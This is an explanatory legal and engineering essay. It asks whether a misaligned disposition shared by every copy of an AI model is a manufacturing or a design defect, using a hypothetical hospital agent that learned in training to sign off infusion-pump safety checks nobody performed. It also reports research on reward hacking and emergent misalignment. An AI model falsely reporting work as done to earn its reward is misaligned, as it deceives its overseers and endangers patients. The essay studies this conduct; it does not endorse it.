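# Manufacturing defects, design defects and AI failure: how to classify a misaligned goal that every copy of a model shares

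## Kinds of product defect, and how an AI model is made and copied

Product liability law determines when a company must pay for injuries its products cause. Courts in the United States sort these claims by the kind of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, and the maker is liable for it no matter how careful the maker was. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so it is present in every unit. Most products that hurt people are easy to place in one category or the other, but an AI model can fail in a way that seems to fit both.

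In a hypothetical case, a company trains an AI model and sells it to hospitals as an agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own using other software. The agent manages safety checks on infusion pumps, the bedside machines that feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. It works through the maintenance queue and signs off each check in the hospital's records. In training, the company rewarded the model for closed jobs, and every copy has learned to sign off some checks that nobody did. The company never wanted this, and its behaviour specification, the written statement of how it means the model to behave, forbids it. A pump then gives a patient an overdose because of a fault that one of the skipped checks would have caught.

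The agent departs from what the company intended, which points to a manufacturing defect, but every copy does the same thing, which points to a design defect. The classification matters to the patient because on a manufacturing claim she need not show that the company was careless, and its evidence of careful testing is no defence. On a design claim she will usually have to argue about what other agent the company could have built and at what cost, which requires expensive experts and access to the company's training records.

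### The categories in the Restatement

The usual starting point is section 2 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote it. The institute's restatements summarise case law and bind a court only if that court adopts them. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open legal casebook, reprints the text. Under section 2(a), a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) uses the stock example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The bottle's design is sound, but this particular bottle does not match it.

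Under Section 2(b), a product is defective in design when the seller could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and "the omission of the alternative design renders the product not reasonably safe". A model jury charge from New Jersey Courts gives the example of a food slicer without an interlock, so that the blade keeps turning after someone takes off the guard to wipe it. Every slicer of that model can cut off a finger, even though each one is built exactly as designed.

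Section 2(c) covers inadequate instructions and warnings, and applies the test in 2(b) to warnings instead of designs. A typical example is a drug label that leaves out a foreseeable side effect. Hospitals might claim that nobody warned them about the pump agent. That claim would depend on what the company could have foreseen and told them, and would not settle what is wrong with the agent itself.

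Courts have widely adopted this three-way classification but have been less willing to accept the details. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court expressly declined to adopt the Third Restatement in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*, and Sharkey notes that few states have accepted the full requirement of a reasonable alternative design, although most use some version of the weighing behind it.

### What a claimant has to prove

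Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, so the claimant must show what the defendant should have done differently. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to show this, but must still show that the product was defective when it left the defendant's hands and that the defect caused the injury.

A Texas case shows what "defective" demands on the manufacturing side. Tiburicio Ledesma lost control of a nearly new Ford pickup, and afterwards the assembly that held the rear axle to its springs was in pieces. He blamed a manufacturing defect. Ford replied that the parts broke when he hit two parked cars and a kerb. A jury sided with him by eleven to one and awarded $215,380. The Texas Supreme Court sent the case back for a new trial in 2007, because the judge had asked the jury only whether some condition of the truck made it unreasonably dangerous.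 The right question, as the opinion in CALI's chapter has it, was whether the u-bolt on the axle deviated from Ford's "specifications or planned output" in a way that made the truck unreasonably dangerous. Without that question a jury might condemn the design of the truck while believing that it had found a bad bolt, and Texas law does not allow a verdict on design unless the jury finds that a safer alternative existed. The court also refused to treat the breakdown alone as proof of a defect. (Other states are more generous here, under what lawyers call the malfunction doctrine.)

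The pump agent appears to have a manufacturing defect under the Texas wording, because the company has a specification and the agent's conduct deviates from it. But the judges were thinking of bolts, and they quoted with approval a comment in the Restatement that calls a manufacturing defect "a physical departure from a product's intended design". Judges in bolt cases did not have to decide whether a document about good conduct can serve the same purpose as an engineering drawing.

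For design defects, most courts apply a risk-utility test, which weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and against the cost of a safer one. States differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under California's standard instruction, reproduced in Ramakrishnan (2026), *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the claimant must show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the maker must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This helps a patient who cannot see inside a model. New Jersey's jury charge refers to what "a reasonably careful manufacturer" would have sold, which is almost the language of negligence. An older test is based on what an ordinary consumer would expect of the product, but according to Clune (2024), in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, about half the states have abolished or restricted it.

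Liability for manufacturing defects is strict, while liability for design defects is close to negligence, largely because a manufacturing defect can be judged against the maker's own plan. A jury can find the cracked bottle defective by comparing it with the bottler's plan, without deciding how thick glass ought to be. If a slicer matches its plan, the jury has to judge the plan itself, which is hard to do without asking what a sensible designer would have done.

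The contrast is less stark in practice than in the textbooks. Ramakrishnan thinks juries would infer anyway that a product that came out this badly had a careless maker, and that the strict rule for manufacturing defects tends to make that inference conclusive. If he is right, the rule mostly spares the claimant from having to prove carelessness. Proving it would still be the patient's main difficulty, because the company holds nearly all the evidence about how it trained and tested the agent.

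### From the exploding bottle to section 402A

In the nineteenth century an injured person could generally sue only the party who had sold her the goods. New York's highest court broke with that rule in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), which let the user of a car sue its manufacturer for negligence. The patient in the example relies on this change in the law, because her hospital bought the agent and she has no contract with its makers.

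Strict liability took longer, and its best-known statement comes from a case about a broken bottle. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving Coca-Cola from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth bottle broke in her hand and left a five-inch cut. A colleague threw the pieces away, and Escola could not name anything the bottler had done wrong. She relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not ordinarily happen without it. The jury awarded her $2,900, according to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*.

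In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld the award. An engineer from the glass company had testified that it tested about one bottle in every 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, when normal pressure was under 50, and that such tests were "pretty near" infallible. The majority used this testimony against the bottler, reasoning that if reasonable tests could find such a flaw, its presence in a bottle that reached the restaurant suggested that somebody had not taken care.

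Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the reasoning roundabout. He argued that if a jury may reject a manufacturer's evidence of care whatever that evidence is, then negligence has in effect become strict liability, and courts should admit it. The manufacturer, he wrote, can anticipate some hazards and guard against others recurring, while the public cannot. It can also insure against the loss and spread the cost over everyone who buys the product, whereas the same loss may ruin the injured person. And the victim can seldom identify the cause of a defect in a manufacturing process she has never seen. None of these reasons depends on the flaw being confined to one bottle, although Traynor plainly had isolated flaws in mind, since he wrote of injuries that strike "haphazardly".

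His court accepted the principle in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a home power tool. Two years later the American Law Institute included it in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* as section 402A, which made a seller of a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer" liable even if the seller had "exercised all possible care". The vast majority of states adopted the rule.

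Section 402A did not distinguish between kinds of defect. Sharkey explains that it hardly needed to at the time, because most claims were about units that departed from their intended design. In the following decades more claimants challenged the design itself, and courts found the case for strict liability weaker there. They were understandably hesitant, since a verdict about a cracked bottle makes the bottler liable for the harm from that bottle, while a verdict about a slicer's design exposes the maker to claims from everyone cut by that model. By 1998 the Institute had kept strict liability for manufacturing defects and written the alternative-design test for the rest. The Third Restatement was thus developed around products in which a departure from the design normally affected only one unit, and a danger present in every unit was normally part of the design.

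### Weights, training and copies

AI models do not follow that pattern, because of how companies make them. Programmers write an ordinary program line by line, so its behavior results from choices somebody made. A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large array of numbers called weights. The computer turns an input into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in many successive steps, and turns the result back into words or actions. Engineers choose the architecture, which is how the weights are arranged, but they do not choose the weights themselves.

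Ramakrishnan describes how training sets a model's weights. They start more or less at random. A learning algorithm feeds the model the first five words of "The cat sat on a mat", compares the model's guess at the last word with the real one, and shifts the weights a little to improve the next guess. Pretraining repeats this over a vast quantity of text, largely from the internet. The resulting model is good at predicting what comes next and not much else.

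Developers then add other kinds of training, of which reinforcement learning matters most for the pump agent. The model attempts tasks, a reward function scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model will score higher in future. Because the reward depends on the outcome, training can reinforce any method that achieves it, including useful ones that developers did not expect. For example, when developers rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, the models began to write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answered. Training strengthened this habit because it raised the success rate, though no programmer had specified it.

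The pump agent's habit has the same sort of origin. In training, a job counted as closed once the sign-off was in the record. The agent earned the reward whether or not it waited for the check before signing, and earned it sooner if it didn't wait. It therefore acquired a learned disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way that comes from training and that nobody wrote into the model. This disposition is also a misaligned goal, because it aims at an outcome the developer did not intend (closed jobs, checked or not). An engineer who read the entire training recipe (the data, reward signals, architecture and procedure that produce the weights) would find a reward for closed jobs but no instruction to skip a check. Whether the engineer should have predicted the habit from that reward is the sort of question that arises in negligence law.

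People do write some of what shapes a model's behaviour, including the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language that the developer supplies and a customer can often adapt. Ramakrishnan thinks a system prompt can plausibly count as part of a model's design, but he resists saying the same of the weights, which he calls "discovered rather than designed". The distinction matters for the patient's claim because the pump agent's weights may produce false sign-offs even if its system prompt forbids them as firmly as the behaviour specification does.

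When training ends, the weights are a file, and the company runs that file for every customer. Under closed-source release, the most common arrangement for the most capable models, users send requests over the internet and never hold the weights. Under open-source release, anyone can download them. The company doesn't train a new model for each customer in either case. A customer may pay for fine-tuning, which is further training on its own examples, and get a copy with somewhat different weights, but that copy also starts from the common file. A bottling plant risks a new crack with each bottle it makes, whereas copying a file carries no comparable risk of introducing a new disposition and no comparable chance of removing an old one.

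Lawyers noticed some time ago that learning systems would be hard to classify under the two kinds of defect. In Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*, John Villasenor imagined software that reads MRI scans and keeps learning after its sale. If it got better at spotting some abnormalities but much worse at others, he expected a claimant to allege a design defect, arguing that the designers should have built it to learn without that trade-off. If the maker had promised that the software would learn from radiologists' own readings but left that feature out through an oversight, he thought a claimant might allege a manufacturing defect. Every copy sold would lack the feature, so Villasenor was willing to consider a manufacturing defect that affects a whole product line. He did not argue the point, however, and an omitted feature is easier to describe as a departure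 from the plan than a habit that the planned training produced.

### Whether AI software is a product

These categories apply only if the agent is a product. Courts have long judged services, such as a doctor's or architect's advice, by negligence rather than strict liability, and they have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. Software fits awkwardly within the Third Restatement's definition of a product, which covers tangible personal property and other things that are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

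The leading ruling on AI comes from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character A.I. app after her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking with its chatbots, died by suicide. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case go forward. She separated Garcia's complaints about what the chatbots said from her complaints about how the company had built the app. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no reporting mechanism, gave users no way to block indecent content, and had characters that mimicked human mannerisms. The judge held that Character A.I. was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within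 the app".

That holding is narrower than "chatbots are products", which is how people often report it. The judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, when a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. On the constitutional point, she said only that she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage. The features she listed were ones a designer could choose to include or leave out. A disposition that emerged in training is different, and the judge did not say whether it would count as part of the app or as expression.

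No higher court has upheld or reversed the judge's ruling. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a claim, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case page from the free-speech organisation FIRE. In July 2025 the judge declined to certify an early appeal, according to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*. Press reports in January 2026 said the parties had agreed to settle. Goldman had warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that interim victories of this kind might prove to be "false hope" for claimants, and a settlement would not resolve that question.

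Other courts have disagreed about related technologies. In October 2023, a California state court held that social media platforms are not products. The court reasoned that users did not experience the platforms uniformly, even though the platforms ran on a common algorithm, and that product liability starts from the premise that "a product is a static thing" (quoted in Sharkey). It allowed negligence claims to continue. That year, a federal court in California assessed the platforms feature by feature and let several product liability claims proceed. A Missouri appeals court held in *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025) that a ride-hailing app is a product. Ramakrishnan, surveying these decisions in 2026, calls the status of AI models and other software "currently unsettled". California has grouped a set of lawsuits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but this is a clerical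 label and does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

The pump agent is a better candidate than most of this software. The company sells it, and product liability covers only products that are sold or otherwise distributed commercially, so a model that a developer kept for its own use would not be covered. Sharkey would also ask whether the agent is mass-produced or tailored to one client, and it is clearly mass-produced, since it goes to many hospitals with the same weights. The Californian objection is also weaker here. Each hospital gives the agent different pumps and records, but the complaint is about a disposition in the weights, which stay fixed until the company changes them. A defendant's best reply would probably be that a false sign-off is text, and so an "expression". The patient can answer that the hospital relied on the entry as it would on a gauge, that the entry was wrong,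 and that her complaint does not concern any idea it conveyed.

If a court nevertheless classified the agent as a service, she could still sue for negligence. Such claims can succeed. McWaters and Stubblefield report that in March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent in the design and operation of their platforms. But she would have to show that the company had failed to take reasonable care, which a manufacturing defect claim would not require.

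## Random and systematic failure, and why they do not match the two kinds of defect

Safety engineers divide failures into random and systematic ones. As they define them, these categories do not match the lawyers' manufacturing and design defects, and the mismatch helps to explain why the pump agent is hard to classify. The two divisions look similar because a manufacturing defect such as a cracked bottle seems to be bad luck in a single unit, and so might be taken for a random failure, while a design defect such as an unguarded slicer blade is dangerous in every unit, and so might be taken for a systematic one.

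### The definitions in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic and programmable systems working correctly. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the definitions from the 2010 edition. A random hardware failure happens at a random time and results from one or more of the ways hardware degrades. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or some other relevant factor.

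A pump motor wearing out is a random hardware failure. Motors leave the factory with slight differences, so they wear out at different times. Nobody can say which one will stop next week, but an engineer with records of enough motors can predict fairly well how many will stop in a year. According to a note in the standard, systematic failures cannot be estimated this way, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Ladkin writes that "random" here means "your kit breaks", and warns that it does not have its statistical meaning.

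Under another note, every failure of a safety-related system is either a random hardware failure or a systematic one. The standard's examples of systematic causes include human error in the manufacture of hardware, alongside errors in specification, design, installation and operation. If a worker sets a furnace to the wrong temperature and the bolts come out brittle, an engineer would call the breakages systematic and a lawyer would call the bolts defectively manufactured. The systematic class therefore takes in defects of both legal kinds. Software faults fall wholly within it, since code does not wear out. (The computer that runs the code can wear out, but that is a hardware failure.)

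Lundteigen and Rausand's university teaching slides, *Failures and Failure Classification*, describe how a systematic failure arises. Somebody makes a mistake at some stage of the product's life, which leaves a fault in the system. The fault often goes unnoticed until certain conditions trigger it, and it causes a failure whenever those conditions return. Suppose the pump agent signs off undone checks mainly when a technician is running late and the job is about to become overdue. The learned disposition is then the fault, and those conditions are the trigger. A hospital with punctual technicians could use the agent for months without a false entry, although its copy has the same disposition as all the others.

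Language models commonly choose their outputs partly at random, so the agent might wait for one late check and falsely sign off the next. Some engineers would call the false entry a random failure. The entry *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, an oil-industry glossary, defines the term more broadly than IEC 61508 does. It includes failures that occur at random on a given demand, such as a tired worker's slip. Lundteigen and Rausand also accept that one can argue that a systematic fault occurs at random if its trigger does. The odds of a false sign-off still come from the weights, which are the same in every copy. Chance affects which late jobs get a false entry, but the tendency to make false entries has a fixed cause that only a change to the agent or its surroundings can remove.

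### How newer standards treat machine learning

The 2010 definitions do not specifically address learned behaviour. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) argued that all faults of a medical machine-learning system should count as systematic, because IEC 61508 generally assumes that software faults are. It gave biased data sets as an example and compared them to ordinary software bugs, but conceded that no functional safety standard explicitly said so. IEC (2025) has since drafted a revision of the part that contains the definitions.

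ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report reprinted in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives more direct guidance. It uses the IEC definition of systematic failure unchanged. With ordinary safety software, engineers write down what the program must do and trace each piece of behaviour back to a written requirement. In machine learning, according to the report, the choice of training data and the loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) replace that formal specification, so there are no separate requirements to trace behaviour back to. The pump company does have a behaviour specification, but its engineers did not build the weights from it clause by clause. The report adds that successful training does not guarantee a good product, and mentions "reward hacking", in which a model maximises its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage,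 as the pump agent does.

According to the same report, both systematic and random errors can occur during training. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) objects that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, considers only systematic errors in software, whereas machine-learning models are stochastic (they involve chance) and so have random errors as well. The objection is fair for training, which starts from more or less random weights. But for a product sold in copies, the timing of the chance event matters. If the pump agent picked up its habit through bad luck in one training run, this happened before the agent was copied, and every hospital received the same habit, much as every bottle from a faulty mould has the same flaw.

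ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, adds a third label, "output insufficiencies", to systematic errors and random hardware errors, according to the summary in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024). The label fits a model that runs as built on sound hardware but still produces inadequate outputs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) traces erroneous outputs to insufficiencies in the model, which can come from limits in its training data or architecture and which only certain inputs reveal. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes a similar distinction in a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can lead to an accident. Its tree for a camera-based sign detection system lists the detector's insufficient performance separately from random hardware failures.

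"Insufficiency" does not imply that anybody made a mistake, so the word suits a detector that has seen too few signs better than an agent whose reward favoured the wrong behaviour. In both cases, however, the failure combines a fixed weakness with a trigger, as Lundteigen and Rausand describe, and it can recur in every copy that meets the trigger. Under any of these schemes, the agent's habit is not a random hardware failure. That does not make it a design defect, because engineers wrote the schemes to prevent failures and had no need to decide whether a product matched its maker's intentions.

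### Two questions that the legal categories run together

Legally, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. The familiar examples also differ in whether all the units share the flaw. These two distinctions can combine in four ways.

| | Only a few units fail | All units fail in the same conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **Departs from the intended design** | A single cracked part, such as the bottle in *Escola* | A contaminated batch, such as bags of infusion fluid from one dirty tank. **The pump agent belongs here.** |
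| **Matches the intended design** | A design that by its nature fails at random in a few units, such as a pump whose drawings call for a cheap relay that sticks in 1 pump in 5,000 | A design unsafe in every unit, such as the slicer without an interlock |

Both questions lead to the same classification for the bottle, the slicer and most other products, so courts seldom had to say which question mattered.

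The relay shows that the engineers' categories do not match the lawyers'. Every pump follows the drawings, including those whose relay later sticks, so an injured patient would have to bring a design claim against the choice of relay. Yet an engineer would call the sticking a random hardware failure, because the part degrades and nobody can predict which pump will be next. All the pumps carry the risk, but only a few fail. The dirty tank is the reverse case. The fluid has a manufacturing defect because it departs from its formula, but the failure is systematic because it has a definite cause in the production process.

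The pump agent resembles the bags of fluid if the behaviour specification counts as its intended design. But a contaminated batch is limited, and clean bags from other tanks show what the product should have been. The agent's "batch" is the entire product line, so there is no clean copy for comparison, and a finding about one copy's disposition is in effect a finding about all of them. The departure from the specification is a reason to apply the strict rule for manufacturing defects, but the number of copies exposes the company to claims on the scale that made courts hesitate to apply strict liability to designs. Court decisions on defective batches bear on how much weight to give each fact, and they belong with the argument for a manufacturing defect.

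The agent's place in the table also depends on what counts as its design. If the design is the training recipe, the company may have followed it perfectly, in which case the agent belongs one row down, with the slicer. Calling the failure systematic doesn't settle this, because both cells in the right column contain systematic failures.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Whether copies share a flaw matters in practice even before anybody sues. Hospitals and airlines often guard against mistakes by having someone else check the work. Suppose two checkers examine each pump record, and each misses 1 fault in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million.

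Now suppose that 10% of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a confusing form, that makes both miss together. The chance that this cause makes both miss is 10% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The remaining misses are independent and add 0.0009 × 0.0009, which is less than 1 in a million. The total is still about 1 in 10,000, roughly a hundred times worse than before. Eliminating the independent misses or adding a third checker who used the same confusing form would hardly reduce it.

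If the two checkers are copies of the same agent and always respond alike, both miss the same 1 fault in 1,000, so the second adds nothing. Lundteigen and Rausand say more generally that when a systematic fault is replicated, similar conditions will produce a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail together.

A company's defence that its copies choose at random, and so do not always respond alike, is weaker than it seems because the copies still have trouble with the same jobs. Suppose the technician is late on 1 job in 500, and each copy misses the fault on half of those jobs but never on any others. Each copy then misses 1 fault in 1,000 overall. Even if the copies choose independently, both miss the fault on a quarter of the late jobs, or 1 job in 2,000 overall. That is 500 times the rate for two independent checkers that each miss 1 fault in 1,000.

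Hardware engineers have long relied on redundancy. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that physical wear causes independent failures, so duplicated hardware can be much more reliable, but that the same conclusion does not follow immediately for software. One remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used a version of this idea, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings and the system disconnected if they disagreed by too much.

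The approach works as well as the theory predicts only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further random tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

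The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 tests would have had multiple failures. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

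The shared mistakes were mostly subtle. For instance, a program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people who work separately make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame for such errors. About half of the faults they found involved two or more programs, including pairs from different universities.

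Advocates of N-version programming objected so strongly that Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which accuses some critics of misstating what the experiment had done. The original paper acknowledged the experiment's limits. The programmers were students, the programs ran to at most about 1,000 lines, and there was only one problem. The result shows that multiplying failure rates can greatly exaggerate the value of a second version, not that a second version is useless. The question has become topical again because, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports, language models have made it easy to produce many programs from one specification.

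If people at two universities independently made the same mistakes, a hospital has little reason to expect much from checking the pump agent with a second copy of the same weights. A differently trained checker might do better. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, for example by using different teams, training data and formulations of the problem. How much this helps with AI models has to be measured.

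### What each kind of failure means for testing and recall

A shared flaw does have one advantage, which is that testers can study it in any copy. The glass company in *Escola* tested only a sample of its bottles, and a sound result for one bottle could not prove that the next had no crack. With the agent, a tester can put one copy through thousands of jobs, and the results apply to every hospital that runs the same weights with the same instructions and tools. (A hospital that has fine-tuned its copy would need tests of its own.)

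Suppose the company runs 3,000 test jobs and finds no false sign-offs. If the agent's true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, this bound is three divided by the number of clean trials.

Even within this bound, a hospital group that carries out 50,000 checks a year could get up to 50 false sign-offs. Knight and Leveson's entry test had the same weakness. Two hundred clean trials imply a failure rate below about 1.5%, and all 27 programs were within that bound, since the worst failed on about 1% of the later tests. Yet 21 of the 27 contained faults that the entry test had missed. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take about 3 million clean trials. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification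 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot feasibly establish the reliability of software on which lives depend.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If every simulated technician was punctual, 3,000 clean results are almost no evidence about late jobs. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition states that the statistics hold only if the test data resemble what the system will meet in use. It suggests including more of the rare events that could do serious harm. A test might then contain hundreds of late jobs instead of a handful. But someone must first suspect that lateness matters, and IEC 61508 describes the triggers of systematic failures as hard to predict. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning components in safety-critical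 systems.

Recalls differ in a similar way. A bottler that learns of one cracked bottle may be unable to find the others, and a pharmaceutical company with a contaminated batch has to trace where the bags went. The maker of the slicer must reach every owner. The pump company can replace one file on its own servers, and every hospital that uses the agent over the internet will have the new version. If it released the weights for download, it can publish a corrected file but cannot make anyone install it. Swapping one copy for another or restarting the agent would not help. According to a note in IEC 61508, repairs that do not modify the system usually leave the cause of a systematic failure in place.

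Lundteigen and Rausand write that once a systematic fault has been properly corrected, the failure should in theory never return. A learned disposition is hard to correct properly because the company has no faulty line of code to delete, and TR 5469 warns that training data added to deal with one risk can affect the measures already in place against others. The company would have to repeat its earlier safety tests as well as test the new behaviour, because a bad update would also reach every hospital. Even a perfect update changes only the agent's future behaviour. The false entries stay in the hospitals' records, and someone still has to work out which pumps the old version signed off and carry out the missing checks.

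## How far copies and training runs share a learned disposition

Calling the pump agent's habit systematic treats its weights as fixed. But chance affects both the training that produces those weights and each copy's choice of its next word. A false sign-off can therefore look random when compared with the agent's other answers but systematic when compared with the behavior of copies in other hospitals. The classification depends on the comparison, and six comparisons matter here.

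| Compare the false sign-off with | What can differ | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer to the same request | The random draws that pick each word | The weights, the instructions and the job |
| Another job that the same copy handled | The job, and any early draw that later steps build on | The weights and the instructions |
| The same kind of job at another hospital | Local instructions, tools and records | The weights |
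| An agent from a second training run | Starting values, the order of the examples, the solutions the model happened to try | The training recipe |
| An agent from a revised recipe | Data, reward or procedure | What the company wants |
| Another developer's agent | Potentially everything | Much of the internet text and many of the methods |

Suppose the agent falsely signs off 10% of late jobs. A hospital with 20 late jobs a month will average two false entries a month. About 12% of such hospitals (0.9 to the power of 20) will have none in a given month, although their copies are no safer than the others. Within a single job, false entries are not independent of each other. If the agent wrongly writes in its working notes that the technician has finished, it will probably rely on that note at every later step, so one mistake may lead to several false entries.

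Training involves random steps, which engineers usually control with a seed, a number that starts the computer's random-number generator. A new seed changes the order in which the model sees its examples and, in reinforcement learning, which solutions it tries first. These chance differences can grow, because training strengthens whatever earned a reward early on. Even runs with the same seed may differ. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small study of a method for preventing reward hacking, warns that its software libraries can cause this.

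### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They put each question to a model many times, usually at least 30, and used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence:

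error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

We can apply this to the pump agent by scoring each late job 1 if the agent falsely signs it off and 0 if it waits. The right score is always 0. If the agent signs falsely with probability *p*, its average score is *p*, so the squared bias is *p*², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the total error is *p*. The error-incoherence is therefore 1 − *p*. The failure counts as consistent when the rate of false sign-offs is 90% (an error-incoherence of 0.1), but the same habit counts as mostly incoherent when the rate is 10% (0.9).

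Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Difficulty alone did not explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer answers were much more incoherent although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but, in a noisy trend, less coherent on the hardest. The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

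The distinction matters in practice because repetition can cancel scattered errors. If the agent decided each late job three times independently and followed the majority, a 10% rate of false sign-offs would fall to 2.8%. In a test with o4-mini, averaging groups of up to 32 answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to group size but did not change the bias. If the agent favours the false entry on certain jobs, voting makes it choose that entry even more often.

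However, a low rate does not make the habit an accident when classifying the defect, because the weights fix a 10% tendency as firmly as a 90% one. Error-incoherence also cannot show whether a second training run would have produced the same habit. Statisticians normally estimate bias and variance by retraining a model several times, but Hägele and colleagues sampled repeatedly from models that had finished training. Their variance therefore applies to the first two rows of the table, not the fourth.

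Hägele and colleagues also note that bias has two parts, one where the model departs from its training objective and one where the training objective departs from what the developer wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, which had clear right answers. They worry that the second part would dominate where developers specify the objective badly, since greater capability shrinks the other sources of error. The pump company rewarded closed jobs when it wanted completed checks, so a more capable agent might make fewer muddled entries but just as many convenient ones.

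### Fixed dispositions that show only some of the time

Research on emergent misalignment has produced models whose bad disposition plainly lies in the weights but appears in a minority of answers. The name refers to a 2025 result by Betley and colleagues. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they fine-tuned well-behaved models on computer code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. These comparisons tie the wider misbehaviour to the training data, even though nobody had written it into the models.

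*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how often three models, fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data respectively, gave misaligned answers to 168 prompts outside those subjects. Each model gave 1,344 answers, eight per prompt. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

The study also took pairs of ready-made answers, one aligned and one misaligned, and checked whether fine-tuning had made the misaligned one relatively more probable. In each model, it had done so for nine of the ten pairs in a validation set, even though about two-thirds of the generated answers were still acceptable. All the ready-made misaligned answers came from the medical model, which makes the result less surprising for that model than for the other two.

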